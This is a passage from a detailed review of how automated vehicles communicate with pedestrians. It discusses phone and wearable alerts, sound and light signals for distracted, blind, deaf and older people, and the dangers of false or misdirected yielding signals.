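| Both | +11% | +9% |

Without headphones, none of the warnings made a reliable difference. Participants said the robot's motor and wheels were at least as loud as the bell, so they could probably hear the robot coming anyway. With headphones, the phone alert made them speed up, while the bell alone made them slow down slightly.

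Certad and colleagues conclude that auditory warnings become ineffective when people wear headphones. But the slowdown after the bell was statistically reliable, so at least some participants must have heard it. They may have heard it poorly, and a faint bell from an unclear source could make a person hesitate on the tracks, where hesitating is especially dangerous.

Speeding up is not clearly the best response either. For someone walking at a normal pace, speeding up by 11% instead of 2% saves about a fifth of a second over 2.6 m. The analysis also excluded crossings in which the participant stopped to let the robot pass, although stopping to let a tram pass is often the safest response.

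*Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (Del Re, Certad and colleagues, 2025) included those crossings in a second analysis of the experiment. People stopped in 3 of 87 crossings without a warning (3%) and 15 of 82 with one (18%). These figures omit 15 crossings in which participants wore headphones and the bell was the only warning, because they had trouble hearing it. Based on the totals, people stopped in 2 of the omitted crossings.

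Del Re and colleagues calculated how long the robot would have taken to reach the spot that a person crossing in front of it had just left. This margin averaged 2.97 seconds without a warning and 3.41 seconds with one. The difference wasn't reliable overall (p = .10), but it was among headphone wearers (p = .01). Without headphones, the bell produced longer margins than the phone alert, perhaps because a warning from the vehicle itself seemed more urgent. These results are consistent with using sound to warn people who can hear it and phone alerts for those who can't.

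However, the experiment had only ten participants and the robot they walked in front of was noisy, so the results are limited evidence. Conditions were also almost ideal for the phone alert, because participants were holding the phone and looking at the app that displayed the warning, and a person chose when to send it. The experiment tested how people respond to a well-timed alert, but not whether a vehicle could time one that well by itself.

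### Alerts on phones and wrists

Other phone alerts have given encouraging results in simulations. Lanzer and colleagues cite an experiment by Holländer and colleagues in which guidance on the phone's screen helped distracted people make successful crossing decisions in ordinary traffic. The review *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* describes a virtual reality study in which phone users who received text alerts chose larger gaps in traffic. But they looked at the road less than phone users without alerts. They relied on the phone to warn them of traffic, which would put them at risk if an alert failed to arrive.

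A vibrating wristband can alert people who are looking at and listening to something else. Cœugnet and colleagues (2017) tested one in a simulated street with 57 people, most of them aged 60 or over. Participants made fewer decisions that would have ended in a collision when they wore it, but they followed its advice only about half the time. *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians’ road crossing* describes another vibrating system, which researchers tested in virtual reality with 23 people aged 65 to 83 and then in the field. Both devices were for older people who may misjudge traffic, so the results may not apply to a teenager watching a video.

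Alerts also have to be tolerable. *Smombie Guardian* presents a phone app that detects lamp posts, benches and other pedestrians while its user walks. ("Smombie" combines "smartphone" and "zombie".) Its developers compared a coloured border around the screen, a pop-up, a vibration and a sound. People generally found the border and the vibration effective and unobtrusive, but preferences varied, and more obtrusive alerts caused irritation that could lead users to disable the app. False alarms may have the same effect, and the user would then miss all later warnings.

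Headphones could warn distracted pedestrians without the vehicle signaling to them. Columbia Engineering describes a prototype that detects the sound of approaching cars and alerts the wearer. It can have difficulty detecting quiet electric and hybrid cars, which is a drawback because many automated vehicles are electric.

All these devices protect only people who carry them, keep them charged and leave the alerts on. A young child may have no phone, and a wearable costs money. It is also hard to match a phone to a pedestrian. The car's sensors can locate a person precisely but can't identify their phone, and the phone's estimate of its own position may be off by several metres. On a narrow pavement, an error that large is enough to confuse someone waiting with someone stepping out. Having phones broadcast accurate positions would solve this but raise privacy concerns.

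An alert on the phone is therefore a useful extra, but a car has to be safe for people who never receive it.

### A phone user steps off the kerb

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 50 km/h when someone looking at a phone steps off the kerb 30 m ahead and keeps walking at 1.2 m/s. The car is 1.8 m wide and in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, so its path begins 0.85 m from the kerb and ends 2.65 m from it. The pedestrian enters this path after 0.7 seconds and leaves it after 2.2 seconds, about when the car would arrive if it didn't brake.

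A distracted pedestrian needs time to hear a horn, look up and react. If the car honks as they step off the kerb and they take a second to react, they will already be 1.2 m into the road. If they stop there, they will be standing in the car's path. Honking a second earlier would work much better because they would still be on the pavement, but the car would have less reason to honk then.

Braking works whether or not the pedestrian notices anything. If it takes half a second for the software to recognise the danger and the brakes to take hold, and the car then slows at a steady 5 metres per second squared, it would stop after 3.3 seconds, nearly 4 m short of the pedestrian's line. Passengers would feel this deceleration strongly, but most cars can brake considerably harder on a dry road.

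| Time | Car | Pedestrian | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m away, 50 km/h | Steps off the kerb | Start to brake | Arithmetic |
| 0.5 s | 23 m away, 50 km/h | 0.6 m from kerb | Brakes take hold, yielding light comes on | Experiments suggest the light adds little for phone users |
| 1.0 s | 17 m away, 41 km/h | 1.2 m from kerb, in the car's path | Soft or aimed sound if the car can stop, horn if it may not | Indirect evidence for sound, inference for the choice |
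| 2.2 s | 7 m away, 19 km/h | Leaves the car's path | Keep braking | Arithmetic |
| 3.3 s | Stopped, 4 m away | 3.9 m from kerb, in the far lane | Wait | Arithmetic |

The soft sound is useful even though the car is going to stop, because the pedestrian is walking towards the far lane, where another driver may not be stopping. If they hear the sound at 1.0 seconds and take a second to react, they look up 2.4 m from the kerb, about a metre before that lane. Someone who reacts 50% more slowly because of music looks up half a metre before it. The main reason for the automated car to brake before making any noise is that a pedestrian who freezes in front of it at the sound will then be safe.

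Nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence. Sun's cyclists noticed cars earlier when the cars had an alert sound, which supports using the sound, but the cyclists had no phones. The tram bell offers weaker support, and it had no reliable effect on walking speed when people could hear it properly. No independent test has compared an aimed ping with an ordinary horn for someone using a phone.

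A softer sound also has to be fairly loud on a busy street. To be 15 dB above the traffic, it has to reach the pedestrian at about 80 dB(A), only about 9 dB quieter than the horn in the earlier worked example, which would reach them at 89 dB(A) from 17 m away. On a quiet street with a background of 50 dB(A), it could be 24 dB quieter than the horn. A car that measured the noise around it could adjust the volume, and a gradual start would make the sound less startling.

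The pitch of a warning sound also matters. *Effect of Environmental Noise, Distance and Warning Sound on Pedestrians’ Auditory Detectability* reports that street noise affected whether people detected low- and medium-pitched warning sounds, but not high-pitched ones. High-pitched sounds are also easier to aim. But the participants were aged 18 to 28, and people hear high pitches less well as they age, so a warning sound meant for everyone should include lower pitches as well.

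The car should use its horn when braking may not be enough. After half a second of braking, it can measure its tyres' grip. On a very slippery road, it might slow at only 3 metres per second squared and reach the pedestrian's path after 2.7 seconds, still doing 27 km/h. There is no time to try a gentler sound first. If the pedestrian has stopped in the road to finish a message, the car should honk at once, which leaves them 1.7 seconds to react and step aside.

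The decision is harder if the pedestrian is still walking. They would be clear of the car after 2.2 seconds, half a second before it arrived, but a horn might make them stop just before they got out of its path. The software would have to predict where they would be with and without the honk, and no experiment described here provides the data for that. Braking as hard as possible without honking may well be the better choice, though a company would find it hard to explain afterwards.

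The order of the signals hardly matters at shorter distances. If the same person steps out from behind a van 15 m ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h will reach them in 1.2 seconds, about as long as they need to react to a horn. It will still be doing about 29 km/h, even if it brakes at 8 m/s² after the half-second delay. At 30 km/h, the car could brake at a gentler 5 m/s² and stop almost 4 m short of them without using its horn.

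## Signals for blind, deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians

A blind pedestrian cannot see a light band, however bright, and a profoundly deaf pedestrian may not hear a bell even at the loudest volume acceptable on a street. Pedestrians distracted by a phone or headphones, by contrast, can look up or take the headphones off.

*Including People with Impairments from the Start* (Colley, Walch and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 29 publications on communication between vehicles and pedestrians and found that over 65% of the concepts relied on visual signals alone. Those concepts exclude blind people. It is also unclear whether they suit deaf people, because researchers had hardly ever asked deaf people to try them.

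### What speech adds to a light

The loss of the human driver particularly affects deaf pedestrians. In an Italian field study by Pecchini and Giuliani, deaf pedestrians sought visual contact with drivers and gestured to them to slow down. Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* and report two studies of their own on what could take the driver's place.

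In initial focus groups, six deaf or hard-of-hearing people and six specialists ranked six visual designs. A pulsing light band came first, followed closely by text and a symbol. The lowest-ranked design was a small light that pointed at the pedestrian to show that the car had detected them.

Xu and colleagues had 32 people, 16 of them deaf or hard of hearing, cross a virtual two-way road. The yielding car had either no visual signal, a light band alone, a light band with the words SLOWING and STOPPED, or a light band with a standing and then a walking figure. In half of the conditions, the car also played the spoken messages "I'm deaccelerating" 1.5 seconds after it began to slow and "I'm stopped" once it had stopped.

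People crossed sooner when the car had a visual signal. Without one, they stepped into the road 7.1 seconds after the car began to slow, compared with 6.4 seconds with the band and about 6.0 and 6.1 seconds with added text or figures. Speech made no reliable difference, but it was at a disadvantage because the first message ended almost three seconds after the light began to pulse. In a Wizard-of-Oz study by Bindschädel and colleagues (2023), however, people decided faster when the vehicle announced its intention aloud.

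Speech made people feel better about crossing. Average trust rose from 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5, and the feeling of safety from 1.2 to 1.7 on a scale from −3 to 3. Speech improved usefulness ratings mainly when the car had no visual signal. In that case, the rating rose from 0.07 to 0.84 on a scale from −2 to 2. When the car already displayed a light with text, adding speech raised the rating only from 1.44 to 1.59, which was not a reliable gain.

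Only nine of the 16 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants said they could hear the speech. Three others struggled, and none of the four who used British Sign Language could make out the words unaided. Two of those four heard nothing, but one of the two could hear the message when the researchers replayed it afterwards. Xu and colleagues suspect inattentional deafness, which means failing to notice a sound while concentrating on a demanding visual task. If so, people with good hearing might also miss a message while watching traffic.

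The deaf and hard-of-hearing group nevertheless gave ratings similar to those of the hearing group. Three of the four sign-language users thought speech would help other people, so some of the ratings may reflect goodwill more than personal benefit.

Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants also looked at the car for longer than hearing participants did, 5.0 seconds against 3.3. Xu and colleagues attribute this to caution, which is plausible, but age could explain some of the difference, since the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were 46 years old on average and the hearing participants were 26.

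### When the street is noisy

Many of the same researchers ran a second virtual reality experiment, on background noise, reported in *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026). They tested 25 people they classed as hearing and 11 deaf or hard-of-hearing people who all wore hearing aids or implants. The two experiments probably shared some participants, since several match in age, sex and hearing loss.

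Every yielding car had a light band and text. It made its ordinary running sound, either alone or with a bell or a voice. The voice said "I'm stopping" three times and then repeated "I'm stopped" until the person had crossed the first lane. The background noise was either a fairly quiet street at 58 dB or a busy market next to a construction site at 70 dB.

| Could hear | Bell, quiet | Bell, loud | Voice, quiet | Voice, loud |
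|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing (25) | 25 | 21 | 25 | 25 |
| Deaf or hard of hearing (11) | 9 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

The table is generous to the voice, because some of the people who heard it caught only part of the message.

Among the 11 participants, the severity of hearing loss poorly predicted which sounds each person heard. In loud noise, four people heard only the bell, three heard only the voice, two heard both and two heard neither. Three participants said their hearing aids had filtered out the bell as background noise. Hearing aids differ in whether they amplify speech, suppress noise or do both, so one wearer may hear a car that another cannot. Two participants suggested a deeper voice, and one explained that people with high-frequency hearing loss would struggle with the high-pitched one, which is another reason not to rely on high-pitched sounds alone.

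Noise also removed much of the benefit of speech. The table below gives average ratings from all 36 participants. The figures for the running sound, except the 5.5, are calculated from the published averages.

| Sound | Feeling of safety, quiet (−3 to 3) | Feeling of safety, loud | Mental demand, quiet (21-point scale) | Mental demand, loud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sound only | 1.1 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
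| Bell | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Voice | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

On the quiet street, the voice made crossing feel safer and less demanding. Next to the construction site, crossing felt about as demanding with the voice as with no added sound, presumably because people were straining to understand it.

The volume explains why. The bell and voice averaged 65 dB at 2 m, which by the 6 dB rule would be only 51 dB at 10 m. To reach a pedestrian 10 m away at 85 dB, 15 dB above the loud background, they would have to be 99 dB at 2 m. That is close to the volume of a horn, although the message is meant to reassure. The hearing participants showed that speech can be understood well below that level, but only with effort.

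The added sounds made hearing people feel safer and trust the car more. They did not reliably benefit the deaf and hard-of-hearing group, which rated all three sounds close to zero for usefulness. Neither the sounds nor the noise reliably changed where people looked or when they stepped into the road. All participants could see the light and the text, so this experiment cannot show how a blind person would cope with the same noise.

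### What blind pedestrians need to hear

A blind pedestrian needs to know whether a car has stopped, where it is, and whether it has detected them. In 2010, blind people's organisations in the United States joined carmakers to press for a minimum-sound law (Disabled World). The resulting running sound helps blind pedestrians locate a moving car, but the UN rule doesn't require a stationary car to make any sound. An electric car that has just yielded may therefore fall silent, and a blind person can't easily tell whether it is waiting or has gone.

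When a car repeats "I'm stopped" aloud, a blind pedestrian can learn its state from the words and its position from the direction of the sound. In a workshop that Colley, Walch and colleagues held for a 2020 study, blind and low-vision people preferred speech to other sounds. The researchers then compared the message "Cross" with "I'm stopping, you can cross" in virtual reality. Xu and colleagues report that the longer message was less mentally demanding.

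*Towards Adaptive External Communication in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes how the preferred message would work in mixed traffic. A car would say "I'm stopping, you can cross" when it could exchange data with the vehicles around it, and only "I'm stopping" when a manually driven vehicle was present. This sensibly addresses the objection that WALK does not account for other traffic. However, the listener has to notice that the second half is missing, and on a noisy street may not know whether the car left it out or a lorry drowned it out.

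The longer message may also be worse for people with partial hearing. One participant in the noise experiment heard only "Stop" from "I'm stopped", which is as ambiguous as STOP on a display. Someone who heard only "cross" from the longer message would get an instruction without the information that supports it. Designers should therefore check whether each fragment of a message is safe on its own.

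Blind people may well want more information than a sighted designer would expect, at least when they have time to listen. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026) reports an online video study of passengers, 12 with a visual impairment and 23 without. The car announced starts and stops, pedestrians crossing and accident sites, in varying amounts of detail, and both groups benefited from the spoken information. But pedestrians are less free than passengers to listen to such descriptions, because they also have to listen to the road.

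The third question, whether the car has detected the person, is harder to answer honestly. Ionescu (2025), in *Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer for Blind Pedestrians*, reports that University of Maryland researchers are building a dataset because automated vehicles lack "solid data" on how blind people move through streets. A car could detect a blind person feeling for the kerb with a cane, announce "I see you", and still misjudge whether they were about to step out.

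### When several cars talk

A blind person crossing a two-way street has to listen for cars that haven't stopped, and a spoken message from a stopped car could mask their sound. Suppose a car waiting 5 m away plays a message at 65 dB while an electric car approaches in the other lane at 20 km/h with the minimum running sound of 56 dB(A), both measured at 2 m. When the second car is 20 m away, it is less than four seconds from the pedestrian. Sound drops by about 6 dB with each doubling of distance, so the message reaches the pedestrian at 57 dB and the sound of the approaching car at 36 dB.

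That would be a loss, because people with impaired vision can judge approaching vehicles well. Mainz University's *Vision-impaired individuals estimate the arrival time of approaching vehicles surprisingly accurately* describes a virtual reality experiment that presented vehicles by sight, sound or both. Voice messages should include pauses long enough for pedestrians to hear other traffic. Five hearing participants in the noise experiment found the half-second pauses in its message too short, though their complaint was about how the message sounded.

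When two cars both say "I'm stopping", a blind listener also has to work out whether they heard two cars or one car twice. Naming the lane or direction might help, but it would make the messages longer and more likely to overlap. In Xu and colleagues' display experiment, three sighted participants worried that several talking vehicles would be annoying or overwhelming.

A prototype called ÆVITA aims its voice at individual pedestrians to try to avoid confusion about who is being addressed. According to *Towards Adaptive External Communication in Autonomous Vehicles*, it tracks several people's bodies and tells one "It is safe for you to walk", then tells the next that it is "also safe". Each person needs to know who "you" refers to. But much of the energy in speech is at pitches too low to aim narrowly, so two people standing side by side would both hear the first message.

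### Whether light plus sound serves everyone

The usual recommendation is to combine light and sound so that anyone who misses one can rely on the other. This does reach more people, because a light with text serves most deaf people, a voice serves most blind people, and no single signal serves both. Haimerl and colleagues also found support for combinations in an online study of people with and without intellectual disabilities. Sound alone did worse than a visual signal or the two together.

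Combining a voice with a light or text gives a backup only to people who can use both. A blind pedestrian who misses the voice cannot look at the light instead. Seeing the text can also make speech easier to understand. Two sign-language users in the display experiment could hear a sound but could work out the words only with the help of text displayed on the car. Tests with sighted people therefore probably overestimate how well a blind person would understand the same voice in the same noise. Someone who is both deaf and blind gets nothing from the combination and would need vibration or another person's help.

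Combining the signals also bothers some people who don't need both. Sighted, hearing participants in the video experiment with the bell and the drone often disliked getting all the signals at once. In the display experiment, one hearing participant called the speech "overloading", and a hard-of-hearing man called it a hindrance because it interrupted his concentration. But most participants said that speech had helped them. Of the 32, 19 ranked speech first and 13 preferred to do without it.

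Combining two visual signals has worked better. Light with text or figures was trusted more than light alone, and focus group participants pointed out that colour-blind people could use the text and dyslexic people the light. Text suits some sign-language users less well, because English is not their preferred language. Figures don't depend on English, but seven participants read them as traffic signs and took the walking man as advice to cross, which the researchers had wanted to avoid.

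Letting people choose a signal would avoid much of the annoyance. Waymo lets riders find their car by activating its horn, a melody or its lights. This works because the company knows who the rider is and the rider has the app open, whereas a pedestrian who happens to meet the car has no such connection to it. The car could speak only when it detected a white cane, but it would then miss blind people without one and would reveal to everyone nearby that it had classified a pedestrian as blind.

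A better default is probably a light with text, plus a short spoken message that the car plays only while yielding to someone and repeats with long pauses. Blind people would need to test it near other moving traffic. CNIB, a Canadian organisation for people with sight loss, wants crash statistics to record more about the vulnerable people involved, which would help researchers find out whether any such signal reduces injuries.

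### Older pedestrians

Older people often have trouble judging the speed of approaching vehicles, so a signal may help them more. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Bellet, Laurent and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a simulator with 20 people averaging 25 years old and 20 averaging 67. Participants watched an automated car yield in eight ways, varying in braking style and in whether it stopped 5 m or 2 m away. They rated the safety of each stop from 0 to 100, first without a signal and then with one, both as pedestrians and as passengers.

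The older pedestrians were more relaxed about emergency braking than the young group, rating an abrupt stop 5 m away 67 on average, compared with 51. When the older group were passengers and could feel the braking, they rated the same manoeuvre 36 points lower. Bellet and colleagues conclude that older people had difficulty seeing how abrupt the braking was.

The signal combined pictograms on the front of the car with a crosswalk projected onto the road, which blinked amber while the car was slowing and turned green when it had stopped. With the signal, the two groups no longer differed reliably on the 5 m emergency stop, and the gap on the 2 m stop shrank from 15 points to 10. Older pedestrians' acceptance of automated vehicles rose from 56 to 93 out of 100. The blinking may have helped by showing when braking began, but participants always saw the cars without the signal first, so practice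 could explain part of the change. Participants also did not have to cross the road, and the older group consisted of regular drivers, who may have been fitter than many people their age.

Lee, Madigan and Wang (2026) point out in *Crossing in the dark* that much eHMI research has involved younger pedestrians in daylight. Street noise is another neglected problem for older people, many of whom have lost some hearing. The noise experiment included three people over 70, all with hearing aids or implants. Next to the construction site, none could hear the voice, but two could still hear the bell.

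## Signals that are wrong or reach the wrong person

In most of the experiments on yielding signals, a car that signalled it was yielding did stop for the participant, and nothing else was coming. On a real street, the light may come on when the car isn't going to stop. The car may be stopping for a child further along the road, or it may stop for the right person while another car passes in the next lane. Pedestrians who rely too much on the signal are in more danger in all three cases.

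### The light comes on and the car keeps going

Kaleefathullah and colleagues let people get used to a reliable light and then made it fail. In Leeds, sixty people aged 18 to 35 walked across a single-lane virtual street projected around them. Cars came round a corner at 48 km/h. Two-thirds of them yielded, and three-quarters of those pulsed a thick white band of light while yielding. Before the failure, cars that did not yield never lit the band. The consent form told participants that a lit band meant the car was yielding.

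The first 18 cars to light their bands all stopped. The 19th, which was the 37th car overall, lit its band 38 m away but kept its speed and reached the crossing point 2.8 seconds later. Nineteen of the 53 people in the analysis (36%) were on the road as it passed. Twelve earlier cars had kept going without lighting their bands, and only four of these people had been on the road in front of one.

Some of the 19 stepped back in time to avoid being hit, while others had walked more than a metre into the road. Lee and colleagues later summarised the result as about 30% colliding with the car, which overstates it. The analysis also leaves out seven people who, regardless of the light, kept walking in front of cars that weren't stopping.

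Half the participants were used to a light that came on a second before the car braked, and the others to one that came on a second after. The researchers expected the false signal to mislead more of the people used to the early light, but it misled 10 of 28 in that group and 9 of 25 in the other. When the signal was false again on the last trial, five people in the late group were on the road and nobody in the early group was. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that people with the early light had learned to use the extra second to check that the car was slowing, a second that people with the late light did not have. This explanation is plausible, but the difference between the groups was only five people.

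The set-up encouraged reliance in some ways. The researchers had made the band brighter after people overlooked it in a pilot, and the simulation had no sound, so nobody could hear that the car wasn't slowing. But 18 correct signals is very little experience. A commuter might see that many in a week and then go years without seeing a false one.

### Trust after a malfunction

Participants in Leeds rated their trust in the car that failed at about 2 out of 10, but their trust mostly recovered as soon as the next cars behaved properly. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) studied how several failures affect trust and whether age makes a difference.

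Nineteen people aged 18 to 40 and 17 people aged 65 or over watched videos of a car approaching through a car park at 15 km/h. They imagined that they wanted to walk across an empty parking space. A steady cyan light in the windscreen meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would yield. The first 18 videos had correct signals. In the next 18, six signals contradicted what the car did.

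| Average rating | At first | After correct signals | After some wrong signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.75 | 5.32 | 4.04 |
| Usefulness (−2 to 2) | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | not asked | 5.69 | 4.22 |

Even after a third of the recent signals had been wrong, trust remained around the middle of the scale. The older group trusted the light more overall (5.17 against 4.29), and the younger group's usefulness ratings fell further after the failures. Hensch and colleagues cite earlier research in which older people also adjusted their trust less when an automated aid failed. If this carries over to streets, older people, who are the most likely to be seriously injured, would keep relying on a faulty light for longest. However, participants in this study did not have to cross. One of the two malfunctions was also fairly harmless, because the light signalled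 that people could cross and the car then drove straight on, clear of the parking space.

Children may be at least as trusting. *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions* (Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio, 2022) cites a study by Deb and colleagues in which children relied entirely on the signals.

Their own virtual reality study, with 18 people, included the opposite error. Every car signalled that it would not yield, but braked and flashed red if someone stepped out in front of it. Participants knew about the emergency brakes, and over three rounds they came to trust the cars more and crossed faster. If a car signals that it won't stop but always does, people will probably learn to ignore the signal, which is a problem when the car can't stop.

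One proposed cure for too much trust is for the car to display how sure it is that it will yield. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) found that stating this explicitly worked better than conveying it implicitly, and that people felt more positive about the car when the stated confidence was higher. This might help when the car knows it is unsure. It wouldn't help when a fault makes the car confident and wrong, and a pedestrian who reads "80%" still has to decide whether that is good enough to walk in front of a car. (It isn't.)

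### The car is slowing for something else

A light can also mislead people when nothing has broken. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with flashing headlights and a cyan band, some cars gave the yielding signal while slowing for a queue.

The two kinds of braking were hard to tell apart. A yielding car slowed at 2.43 metres per second squared and a queueing car at 1.52, so after one second their speeds differed by only about 3 km/h. But the queueing car was still travelling at about 27 km/h when it reached the pedestrian's path.

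| Share of encounters in which people crossed | No signal | Cyan band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car yielding, 6 to 39 m away | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Car joining the queue, 6 to 39 m away | 11% | 7% | 17% |
| Car joining the queue, any distance | 57% | 54% | 57% |

In the ambiguous range, people crossed about twice as often when the car was yielding as when it wasn't, so its movement gave them some indication of whether it was yielding. The headlights raised crossing by roughly half whether or not the car was yielding, which means they made people more willing to cross but no better at telling a yielding car from one that wasn't.

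The 29 people in the analysis encountered 174 queueing cars with flashing headlights, and 11 of those cars (about 6%) hit them. Cars with the cyan band or no signal hit them three times in 348 encounters. The researchers excluded a 30th participant, whom the queueing cars hit 17 times out of 18. Nine of the 11 headlight collisions came at the first or second queueing car in a block of trials. So people did learn, but partly from being hit in the simulator, and pedestrians can't safely learn that way on a real road.

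The cyan band caused few collisions because people hadn't been told what it meant and took little notice of it, so this result doesn't show that it is the safer design. Kaleefathullah and colleagues did explain their band to participants, and a third of them stepped into the road in response to it. If regulators standardise a yielding light and everybody learns what it means, pedestrians will presumably act on it as readily as they now act on flashing headlights.

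Reliability has a similar drawback, because when a more reliable signal does fail, it is likely to mislead a larger share of the people who see it. The signals in the queue experiment were right four times in five, and people grew more cautious about them. The band had been right 18 times out of 18, and it misled people when it failed.

### The message is for another pedestrian

Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that their "failure" could happen with a car that was working properly, if it lit its band for someone further down the road and had not detected the nearer person. A car braking at a steady 3 metres per second squared passes you at 39 km/h if it will stop 20 m beyond you, and at 20 km/h if it will stop 5 m beyond you.

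Researchers have raised concerns about signals reaching the wrong person more often than they have tested the problem. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) reviews 54 papers that discuss signals among several pedestrians or vehicles. Thirty discuss whom a signal addresses, but only 16 of the 54 report experiments with several pedestrians or vehicles.

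*Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) summarises the most direct evidence, a 2021 test of four designs with two pedestrians. Yielding messages that didn't single anyone out made participants more willing to cross, even when the car was stopping for the other person. The review also describes a study by Hübner and colleagues in which a car gave way to either a pedestrian or a driver. Most participants felt wrongly addressed when the car was signalling to the other road user.

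People can also fail to recognize that a signal is meant for them. In one shared-space study, most participants noticed the light but did not assume it was for them, although each was the only pedestrian there. This mistake delays a pedestrian by a few seconds, whereas acting on a signal meant for someone else can put them in front of a moving car.

A signal can also affect people who never see it, because they may follow someone who crosses in response to it. Chen and colleagues watched groups crossing public roads and found that most people made no effort to check the traffic if somebody was already on the crossing. In a virtual reality study by Colley and colleagues, three simulated pedestrians walked out although the approaching car was signalling that it would not yield, and their crossing affected what the participants did.

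### A second car in the next lane

Road engineers call it a multiple-threat crash when one vehicle stops for a pedestrian and another, in the next lane, hits them. The stopped vehicle often hides the pedestrian and the second vehicle from each other.

For example, a road might have two lanes in the same direction, each 3.5 m wide. An automated van, 2 m wide and too tall to see over, stops in the near lane, 3 m short of a pedestrian, and displays WALK. As the pedestrian sets off at 1.2 m/s, an ordinary car in the far lane is 56 m away, travelling at 50 km/h, and will cross the pedestrian's path in four seconds.

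The van blocks the view for the first two seconds. When the pedestrian and the driver can see each other, the car is about 27 m away and the pedestrian is 1.6 seconds from stepping into its path. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², the car hits the pedestrian at about 34 km/h.

A pedestrian who paused at the edge of the van and looked would be safe, but WALK removes the reason to pause. Even "I am stopping" prompts the person to start crossing, and they may not think about the far lane until they are in it. The van could do more by stopping earlier. If it stopped 10 m short, the pedestrian and the car's driver would see each other about half a second sooner, with the car 35 m away, and the driver would just manage to stop.

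Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads*, tested a similar scene in virtual reality with 54 people in their twenties. Two driverless trucks or two driverless cars stopped in the near lane, and another driverless car approached in the far one. The main measure for the far lane was the pedestrian's time advantage, which at any moment is

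time advantage = car's distance / car's speed − pedestrian's distance / pedestrian's speed,

with both distances measured to the place where their paths cross. The researchers took the lowest value as the two closed in on that place.

The advantage was about 1.5 seconds smaller behind trucks than behind cars. People rated the far lane as riskier behind a truck and reached it a second later, but waiting let the hidden car get closer, which accounted for about a quarter of the reduction. Ye and colleagues attribute the rest to the blocked view, although this is only the part that the later entry doesn't explain.

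They then tried three warnings in the worst case, with trucks, rain and a hidden far car that wasn't going to stop. The words "Caution blind spot" appeared on the side of the truck or on the road ahead of the hidden car, or the participant heard a three-second alarm. The projection on the road worked best overall, which makes sense, since it was the only warning that showed where the danger was. The alarm was at a disadvantage because it sounded when the encounter began, not when the hidden car became a threat. The bigger difficulty is that the hidden car has to project the warning, and the car most likely to come past without stopping is an old one with a human driver and no projector.

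Pedestrians also have more to keep track of when several vehicles give signals. On a test track, people missed light patterns because they were looking back and forth between two automated cars. When two cars played spoken messages at the same time in virtual reality, some participants heard only one message, or an echo. In an experiment by Holländer and colleagues, individual cars projected crosswalks onto the road, which left people standing in the first lane while they waited for the second to clear.

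Tran and colleagues also describe a mixed-traffic experiment by Mahadevan and colleagues, in which people were more careful around vehicles without a signal. So people don't automatically assume that a car is stopping because the one beside it is.

### What an early signal costs

Wiring the light to the brakes would keep it from coming on falsely while the car is holding its speed. This would have prevented the failure that Kaleefathullah and colleagues staged. It would also prevent the car from signalling before it slows, and in both Munich and Leeds people were ready to cross soonest when the signal came that early.

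In Munich, a signal that changed as braking began kept about three-quarters of the benefit of the earliest signal. Waiting until then gave up the other quarter, about 0.3 seconds per car, which seems a modest loss for making the worst kind of false signal impossible.

Suppose, to use invented but not unreasonable numbers, that the automated cars in a large city signal that they are yielding a million times a day, that each signal saves a pedestrian one second, and that one signal in 100,000 is false. Pedestrians would save about 280 hours a day in total, but there would also be ten false signals a day. At the rate in Leeds, three or four people would be on the road as the car went past. Emergency braking would save many of them if the car had detected them, and most people on a real street would be less trusting than participants who had just read that the light meant yielding. Even so, one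 error in 100,000 would be far too many, and no experiment with 60 people can show that a system has a lower error rate.

Wiring the light to the brakes does not solve the problem of the queue. Both signals in that experiment came on exactly when the car began to brake, and the headlights still led people into its path. The software would also have to show the signal only if the car was going to stop before reaching that particular person. Once the light was on, the software could commit the car to stopping, even if the original reason for stopping had gone.

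### Aiming the signal, linking cars or leaving it off

Limiting a message to the car's own intent is the simplest remedy for the second-car problem. It helps much less when two people are waiting, because "I am stopping" is true for both and each may act on it.

A car can try to show which pedestrian its signal is for. Tran and colleagues list lamps that send separate beams to different people, displays that mark a pedestrian's position with a dot, and projections that mark where the car will stop. The projections seem the most useful, because someone standing between the car and the marked spot can see that the car will pass them before it stops. Aimed sound could also help people tell whether a signal is meant for them. But aiming a signal controls only who receives it, and other people may follow that person across without having received a signal themselves.

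Cars could also share information, so that a car signals only when every lane is clear. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tests linked visual signals and examines how much people need to know about them beforehand. An earlier trial had mixed results because participants weren't familiar with connected vehicles. Ordinary cars are again the larger problem, because they aren't on the network.

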